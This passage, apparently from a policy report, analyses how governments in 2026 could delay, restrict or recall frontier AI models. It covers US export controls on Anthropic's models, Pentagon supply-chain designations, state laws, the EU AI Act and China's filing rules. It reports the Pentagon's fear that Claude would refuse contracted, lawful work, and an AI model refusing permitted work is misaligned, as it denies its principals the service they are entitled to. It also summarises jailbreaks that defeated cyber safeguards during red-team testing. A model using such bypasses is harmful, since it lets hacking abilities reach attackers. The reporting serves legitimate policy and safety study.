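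Anthropic gave more detail about what it had done and promised in return. It had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. It promised officials earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to alert officials to serious jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic said it had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so part of what it promised was to continue existing work.

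The company also started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same thing. On June 12, the company and the government had no agreed scale of this kind.

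Commerce's own testers, at CAISI, may have thought better of Fable 5's safeguards than the order suggested. Jeffrey Kessler, head of Commerce's export-control bureau, BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI has not published its assessment, and a strong safeguard may still be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model. Still, if Anthropic reported CAISI's view correctly, the government should have given Congress a fuller explanation than Kessler's.

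Anthropic's release was also conditional, because Commerce kept the right to restore the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The terms of those commitments are not public, and Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for restoring the requirement and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to further partners, but it kept coordinating with the government over which ones could have it, so that part of the order seems to have continued as a request.

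At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's June executive order. The order describes that path as voluntary. Kessler's remark came too late to influence OpenAI's decision in June, but a developer that receives a future request could cite the remark as evidence of a threat.

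### How export controls reach a company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products and knowledge that also have military uses. BIS administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Exporting ordinarily means sending or taking an item out of the United States. The regulations also cover reexports, which move an item from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change an item's user or use within a foreign country.

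The regulations also cover deemed exports, because knowledge can cross a border without anything being shipped. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in San Francisco explains controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague on a work visa, that counts as an export to India, and the employer may need a licence.

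An exporter normally finds out whether it needs a licence by checking the item against a published list and then considering the destination, buyer and intended use. In an is-informed letter, BIS tells one company, usually in private, that it needs a licence for something the published rules had not restricted. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a public rulemaking. Kessler told Congress that the letters also don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

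BIS has often used such letters to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received letters about sales to China as recently as 2025. Nvidia could comply by turning down orders from one country, but Anthropic's letter covered every foreign person in the world, including those inside the United States.

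According to an article by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which concerns emerging technologies, and section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which concerns foreign military intelligence. Under either provision, the government also had to show that export law covered the models and that giving people access to them was an export.

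### Is a model "technology"?

The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. A blueprint for a missile engine is technology in this sense because it helps someone build the engine.

The weights fit export law better than any other part of an AI system, and Rozenshtein calls them the actual technology item. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put certain model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. By June 2026 the government was therefore controlling a model without a published category for it. Mayer Brown thinks this is the first time Commerce has treated a model itself, and not just its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The definition of technology also seems to require some other item that the model helps to develop, produce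 or use, and Lutnick did not identify one for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

Rozenshtein suggests a way to fill that gap. The regulations already cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a model writes instructions needed to develop or use such tools, those instructions might count as technology, and the user in Moscow who reads them has received them. This is probably the government's best argument, because it concerns the harm officials feared.

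But it would support a narrower order than the one Anthropic received. Most answers from Fable 5 have nothing to do with cyber weapons, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and never mentioned particular outputs. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, which is also at issue in the dispute over the Amazon report.

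Anthropic might have had a defence even if the models counted as technology. The Harvard essay notes that the regulations exempt software a company has already distributed widely, a rule that reflects the First Amendment's protection of access to information. The defence looks weak for Fable 5 because, although millions of people had used the service, none had received the model.

### Is remote access an export?

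People use Fable 5 over the internet. BIS considered similar arrangements for cloud computing in advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to the Mondaq article, BIS consistently held that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions are still on the bureau's website, and the cloud industry has relied on them to build its foreign business.

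The rules on deemed exports create a similar difficulty. They apply only to a "release", and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The Harvard essay also compares hosted models with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, which people can hardly read. Giving a foreign person object code inside the United States is not a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct some of the source code from it, and someone who sends prompts to Fable 5 receives less than object code.

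The government could reply that access to Fable 5 in effect transfers the technology, because of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. A foreign laboratory might gain much of Fable 5's ability this way without seeing the weights. Anthropic has strengthened this argument by warning repeatedly that foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, have extracted abilities from its models. Distillation is a real risk, but because it takes so many questions, it could justify limiting how many a customer may ask, or banning particular laboratories, much more easily than a ban that also covers a lawyer in Toronto who wants help with a contract.

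Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, objects that export rules assume separate transfers, while a hosted model is available continuously. A company can apply for a licence to ship a machine to a named buyer, but it isn't clear what a single licence for a chatbot would cover. Licensing each user would be unworkable with hundreds of millions of users. One licence for everyone would come close to permission to release the model, and Trump's executive order disclaims any power to require such permission.

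In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to items the regulations already cover. The bill was still pending that summer. Mayer Brown infers that Congress thought BIS lacked this power. The inference has some force, since the House would have had little reason to pass the bill if BIS clearly had the power, but it isn't conclusive. Legislators sometimes pass bills to settle doubts about a power an agency may already have, and a bill that only one chamber has passed does not change the existing Act.

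The order had a stronger legal basis when applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom work directly with the weights. If the weights are technology, giving these employees access to them is probably a deemed export. As Rozenshtein observed, this part of the order was also the most likely to backfire, because it could lock out researchers needed to fix the problem. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's employees for Mythos 5 but kept the ban on ordinary foreign users, so for that model he gave up the application with the strongest legal basis.

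### The emerging-technology ground

The government can make a respectable case under section 4817, which requires Commerce to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Paragraph (b)(1) allows interim controls and gives the example of informing a person that a licence is required, as Lutnick did. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software is new and plainly matters to national security. The section lists no target countries, so it does not limit a control to China or Russia. In a law review article on the Act, Cremean (2026) treats section 4817(b) as authority to extend export jurisdiction to foreign countries.

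The problem is that the interim controls apply to technologies the government has already identified under the same section, and it must identify them through a process that includes several departments and public comment. The four House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. Kessler told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. But he was comparing is-informed letters with licence applications, and the requirement in section 4817 is separate.

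As written, the section requires a technology to be identified before Commerce can control it, and lets Commerce move quickly only in imposing the control afterwards. The government might answer that an interim control is useless if it has to wait for public comment, because it would come too late. That is a sensible reason for Congress to allow emergency controls on technologies that nobody has yet identified, but this section does not allow them.

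### The military-intelligence ground

Section 744.22 covers the possible use of American products by the military intelligence services of a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Paragraph (b) lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach, or be diverted to, one of those services. BIS doesn't have to identify an emerging technology or ask for public comment first.

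The risk is plausible, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give it a factual basis in the public record. It is harder to explain how a rule about named countries supports a ban that covers Canada and Japan.

The government's best argument here is the risk of diversion, because a ban limited to addresses in China would be easy to evade. A Chinese intelligence officer wouldn't open an account under his own name and address. He might use a company in Singapore or pay a contractor in Germany, and Anthropic has said it cannot verify nationality in real time. If the company can't tell which foreign users work for a hostile intelligence service, any foreign account might give such a service access.

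But almost anything sold online can be passed on, so the same reasoning would let BIS turn every rule about one country into a rule about the whole world, making the list of countries pointless. The regulation also refers to *specific* exports, which is hard to reconcile with an order covering all exports to everyone. And an American accomplice could pass on a model's answers just as easily as a German contractor, yet the order did not apply to Americans. The diversion argument would better support a requirement to verify foreign customers or to refuse those with suspicious ownership. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or use.

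The emerging-technology section could support a worldwide control, but only after a process that Commerce apparently skipped. The military-intelligence rule allows a letter without that process, but only for a limited set of countries. Citing both provisions does not solve either problem, because neither lets BIS control a technology that nobody has identified, in countries the rule does not name. Both also depend on remote access counting as an export. Rozenshtein was right to call the legal framework "facially plausible" on June 15, before the letter's text was public. Based on the text Bloomberg published the next day, the case for controlling the weights is fair, but the case for cutting off every foreign user is weak.

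Mayer Brown suggests that, instead of writing to Anthropic, Commerce could decide which technical features make a model dangerous and then publish a control in 0Y521, a temporary category of the export list. Every developer could then see whether the control covered its model. Just Security says that public guidance on the threat, and on how to remove it, would have reduced the suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over its designation as a supply-chain risk.

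### Why a court can do so little

An export-control order can survive a lawsuit even if its legal basis is weak. Most people who challenge a federal agency rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires agencies to consult the public before making rules and lets courts strike down decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. But 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act from most of that statute, including its chapter on judicial review.

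The exemption weakens several objections to the June 12 letter. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that abandons a long-held position must normally admit the change and explain it, so a court would ordinarily have asked BIS why it departed from its three advisory opinions. A court applying the Act would also have looked for evidence behind the claim of unacceptable risk.

A challenger can still argue that the agency acted entirely outside its powers, but the standard is very demanding. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese clothing maker challenged Commerce's decision to put it on a trade blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company had to show that Commerce had plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit on its authority, and that the company was unlikely to do so. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme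 Court compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

Under that standard, a court might let the order stand even if it thought BIS had misread the word "release". A more promising argument is that the government skipped the process that section 4817 makes mandatory, but the government would reply that section 744.22 was sufficient on its own. Constitutional claims are also available, including the argument that restricting access to a model restricts speech.

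One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Legion is an American company that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction to block its enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and was building the model into its products. Legion also employed developers in Canada, which made it a good plaintiff because the order would have cut them off even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans. And Legion could trace its loss directly to the government, since it claimed that Anthropic had acted only "under threat of enforcement consequences" (quoted in TechRadar's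 *'Way out of line'*).

Legion's main claim was that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, because no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. It also argued that Fable 5 and its outputs were "informational materials", which the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main statute behind American economic sanctions, protects from control. A weakness of the second argument is that neither of the grounds Lutnick cited comes from that statute.

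Legion sued eleven days after the order, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, and the case was over by July 31, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on BIS's reading of its own powers, so a developer that receives a similar letter would have to start the argument from the beginning.

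## Other legal powers to delay, restrict or withdraw a model

The US government would need laws other than export controls to keep a model from Americans as well as foreigners. The main candidates are poorly suited to this because Congress wrote them to speed up military production, act against foreign threats, and keep sabotaged equipment out of government computers. The European Union and China have laws aimed specifically at the release of models.

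### Compelling supply: the Defense Production Act

In a contract dispute in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he said that if it refused he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

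Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president, or a department acting for him, place a priority order, which a company must accept and fill before its other customers' orders. The government must consider the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", an easy standard to meet. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can face a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

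A priority order requires a company to supply something but does not forbid it from supplying others. A big enough order could still delay a release. If the Pentagon claimed most of a developer's computing capacity for two months, the developer might not have enough left to serve a new model to the public.

The Act's allocation power comes closer to a ban. It lets the government control how companies use materials, services and facilities. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, an allocation order can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, which, read literally, might include a model. But the regulations reserve allocation for shortages that priority orders can't solve, and the Act restricts control of the general civilian market to materials that are scarce and essential to defence. A developer can serve the same model to another customer without using it up. Chips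 are scarce, so the government would have a better case for diverting a developer's chips than for forbidding the launch of its model.

The Act also lets the government demand information, including by subpoena. President Biden used this power in an October 2023 order that required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A future president could reinstate the requirement and make reports due before release, but a developer that had reported would be free to launch.

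A company could challenge an order in federal court, since the Act exempts its regulations from the usual rule-making procedures but not from judicial review. Anthropic would have had a good argument that the government can require a company to fill government orders first but cannot demand a product the company doesn't make, such as a version of Claude retrained to drop its refusals. No court has decided that question, because Hegseth did not carry out this threat. Most of the Act also lapses unless Congress renews it.

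### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows the president to block or prohibit a wide range of transactions after declaring a national emergency. The emergency must concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and the transactions must involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

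Those conditions make the Act useful against foreign developers. In 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based on it to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States or updating copies already there. The department could treat a Chinese chatbot in much the same way.

The government would have a much harder time using the Act against an American model sold to Americans. It could point out that OpenAI has foreign shareholders, including Japan's SoftBank, and courts have accepted broad readings of "any interest" in sanctions cases. But that theory would let the president stop almost any large American company from selling anything at home, and judges would probably look for a way to avoid that result. Internal use by a developer's American staff would be even further from the Act's purpose.

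Congress also exempted "informational materials" from the Act, as Legion argued in its suit over Fable 5. In 2020 two federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to restrict TikTok. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs, so a president cannot count on courts to read it broadly. Courts rarely question the declaration of an emergency. But Congress did not exempt agencies acting under this Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a developer would have more legal arguments than Anthropic had in June.

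### Supply-chain designation

Hegseth carried out his other threat on February 27, about an hour after Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He announced on X that the Pentagon would designate the company, and that no business working with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On March 4 the Pentagon sent Anthropic formal notices under two statutes that look alike but have produced opposite results in court.

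Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from sensitive military and intelligence computer systems. The Secretary must identify a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. The Secretary must also consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

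Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives the head of any federal agency a similar power over that agency's purchases. Its definition of risk covers "any person", rather than an adversary, who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond, but the agency can shorten the process for an urgent national security reason. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a supplier has 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

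Anthropic sued under both statutes on March 9. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for the Northern District of California suspended the section 3252 designation within weeks and ruled for the company on August 27. The Pentagon justified the designation only with a four-page memo, written after Trump's and Hegseth's posts, in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that it could not, because once the Pentagon has a Claude model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before approving it. Two days after calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

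Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them. She also found that they had given it no hearing beforehand, that the designation did not meet section 3252's definition of a risk, and that the section did not allow Hegseth to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on non-military work. She counted the Defense Production Act threat against the government too, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling the company a danger to it.

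The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict. On September 25 the court upheld the designation two to one.

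Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by contract. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", and thought the procedural failings harmless because a fuller process would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions was the kind of risk the Act covers.

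The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and the different wording of the two statutes explains much of the split. It doesn't explain the disagreement about retaliation, because the same officials made both designations in the same week after the same dispute. Lin's factual argument was stronger. The majority's fear makes more sense for a future Claude than for one the Pentagon already had, and the Pentagon should find out in its own tests whether a future model refuses too much before anyone relies on it.

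Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's permanent injunction protects Anthropic from the broader ban, and other agencies can still buy from the company.

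Neither statute lets the government stop a developer from releasing a model, selling it to the public or using it internally. But designation can still put pressure on a developer by reducing its revenue. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. An official who wanted a release delayed could threaten a designation, although Lin's ruling would help a developer that had objected in public.

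The Pentagon used this power to get fewer restrictions on a model, but the Commerce Department issued its June order because it thought Anthropic's safeguards were too weak. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, restrictions a developer adds to satisfy one department could become another department's reason to exclude it. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation of Supply-Chain Risk* notes that the ruling may extend the Act from hostile or compromised suppliers to domestic companies whose terms conflict with what an agency wants to do. Foreign suppliers are still the more familiar target. Howard and Lerman (2026), in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, treat the federal restrictions on DeepSeek as a sign that supply-chain powers are becoming more important.

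### What American states can require

In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and contains no such ban.

Under SB 53, developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations must publish a report on a new model before or when they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law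 therefore gives developers a reason to delay a release until the report is finished, but it doesn't let the state block a release because of what the report says.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The final text, which applies from January 1, 2027, drops the prohibition and follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

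Illinois' SB 315 appears to follow the same pattern but adds independent audits. An auditor can report that a developer has broken its own safety rules, which may embarrass the developer into delaying a release, but the report does not legally require a delay.

So none of the three lets a state official block a release, and the two best-known attempts to write a ban into state law failed when they reached the governor. (State attorneys general have separate powers over charities, which matter for OpenAI's ownership.) A developer could challenge a state's demands as compelled speech, or argue that federal law overrides them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

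### The European Commission's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, a standing power to take a general-purpose model off the market. This is the clearest example of such a power in a democracy, and the Commission uses it through its AI Office. Developers have had duties under this part of the Act since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

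Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model if the documents it has requested are not enough to judge compliance. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or other means, including source code. Under the American review scheme, reviewers get the same kind of access only if the developer consents.

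Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for a risk to be reduced only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the Act sets no separate test for withdrawal, the most severe measure, beyond the general requirement that it be "necessary and appropriate". EU courts would probably require the Commission to explain why a milder measure would not work. Before requesting a measure, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and can make the provider's promises binding.

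The Act calls these measures "requests", but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The provider has a right to be heard before it is fined, and it can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel, lower or raise a fine. It must normally keep complying during the case unless a judge temporarily suspends the decision.

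It is less clear whether the Commission could stop a model before its first release. Article 93 concerns making a model available on the market, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before that point. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will reach the threshold for systemic risk. The developer may know this during training, so the Commission could question it well before launch. But the better reading is that the Commission can restrict or recall a model once it is on the European market, and that purely internal use mostly falls outside the Act.

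No restriction or recall under Article 93 is publicly known, but the power was only four months old in early December 2026. In March 2023, before that power existed, Italy's privacy regulator used data-protection law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes.

### Approval before launch in China

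China requires companies to get the government's permission before release. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which in practice covers nearly every public chatbot. The company tests its own service and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The provincial office then passes them to the national office.

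The "filing" process works as a licence rather than a notification, because officials can test the model themselves and send the company back to fix it. Technical guidance from February 2024 calls for companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The 5% limit keeps a chatbot from passing easily by declining every political question.

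The CAC counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024, 238 of them filed that year, and the total passed 600 in November 2025. Applications that only build on a listed model can use a simpler local registration. Waiting times are harder to establish. An employee of one AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the process took months. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public on August 31, 2023, 16 days after the rule took effect, although they had been preparing for longer.

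The rule covers services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there, so a laboratory can use a new model internally while it waits for approval. If a company launches without filing, officials can order it to suspend the service. The company could in principle ask for an administrative review or sue, but if it needs the same regulator's approval for its next model, it has a strong incentive not to.

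China's system shows that a government can require permission before release and still have hundreds of models reach the public. It is weaker evidence about how long a review of hacking ability would take, because much of the testing covers political and social content. Running a bank of test questions is also far quicker than running the multi-step attacks that Britain's AI Security Institute used on Mythos Preview.

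### Testing without a veto in the United Kingdom

Britain's AISI relies on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. No statute lets it demand a model, set a release date or block a release. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September, the institute could not legally compel the company to share it. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed any.

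British regulators could still act against a service that broke some other law, as Italy's did, but a dangerous ability to hack is not in itself grounds for action. AISI's influence comes from its findings, which may lead a developer to fix a flaw or another government to use a power that Britain lacks.

### The powers compared

| Power | Who may use it | What they must show | What it can stop | How to challenge it |
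|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | The president and departments acting for him | A national defence need; scarcity as well, to control the civilian market | Not release directly; could divert computing capacity from a launch or from internal use | Federal court |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president, then agencies | A declared emergency with a foreign source, and a foreign interest in the property | Release and sale of foreign models; doubtful for American models sold at home or used internally | Federal court, including under the Administrative Procedure Act |
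| Section 3252 designation | Secretary of Defense | A risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary, with no less intrusive measure reasonably available | Use in sensitive military and intelligence systems only | Federal district court; Anthropic won in August 2026 |
| Section 4713 designation | Head of a federal agency | A risk that someone may manipulate a product; no hostile motive needed, according to the D.C. Circuit | That agency's purchases and its contractors' work for it | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days; Anthropic lost in September 2026 and has asked for a rehearing |
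| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | State officials | A breach of duties such as disclosure or incident reporting | Nothing; penalties only | State or federal court |
| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | Release and continued sale in the EU; purely internal use mostly exempt | EU courts |
| China's filing system | Cyberspace Administration of China | Nothing; the company must show that its service passes | Public launch and continued service; not internal use | Administrative review or lawsuit, in principle |
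| UK testing by agreement | AI Security Institute | Not applicable | Nothing | Not applicable; the developer can decline |

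## What a delay achieves and what it costs

When a government holds back a model, developers and officials get time to test it, repair its safeguards and prepare public agencies, and defenders can fix software before attackers can use the model against it. Fortune described the aim of the GPT-5.6 limits as keeping the model's abilities away from bad actors and hostile states. But a delay does that only until the model is released a few weeks later, so the value of the 2026 delays depends on what people did with the time.

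### What changed before the models came back

Altman said on July 9 that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration, but he did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Federal reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions, according to Quartz (2026). According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), partners helped test and strengthen the safeguards during the preview. None of these accounts describes a fault that was found because of the extra 13 days.

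Much of the testing took place before the delay. OpenAI had already reported 700,000 chip-hours of automated attacks in its June 26 announcement, and it gave roughly the same number on July 9. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private teams began attacking the safeguards on June 3, 23 days before the preview. They worked for more than a month, and OpenAI says that before the launch it dealt with everything they found. The delay probably gave them about two more weeks before the public had the model. That is a real benefit, but OpenAI does not separate what they found in those weeks from what they found earlier.

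The system card also describes a successful repair. OpenAI's automated search found a universal jailbreak that barely reduced the model's hacking skill. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of tasks in the CyberGym benchmark, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary model. The attack succeeded 10% of the time against the safeguards then in place. After OpenAI strengthened them, the same attack stopped working.

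Blocking one jailbreak is easier than blocking all of them. Britain's AISI got past the cyber safeguards in every round of testing before the launch. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. AISI's testers could see much more of how the safeguards worked than a real attacker could, but the administration still approved a model whose safeguards skilled testers could probably have defeated. A government that waited for unbreakable safeguards would never approve anything, so a delay for repairs needs a more modest goal, such as making attacks slow and expensive.

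The repair is easier to identify at Anthropic, which trained a classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. But if weaker models could already find the same flaws, as Anthropic's tests indicated, blocking the technique in Fable 5 protected very little. Anthropic could also have trained the classifier while the model was still on sale. The shutdown makes more sense if the bypass was as dangerous as officials believed.

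Anthropic also used the period to begin a shared scale for rating jailbreaks, set up round-the-clock monitoring of serious reports, and start a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. These measures may be more useful than the classifier because they can also help with later models. None required the model to be offline, and the programme for outside researchers had to wait until Fable 5 was available again.

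### Letting defenders go first

The best evidence about a head start for defenders comes from Project Glasswing. Anthropic set it up without a government request, but it gave defenders the same kind of head start officials wanted in June, and for longer.

By May 22, some 45 days after the launch, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison isn't controlled, since the two versions contained different code and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

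Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these, judged 1,587 real, and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%).

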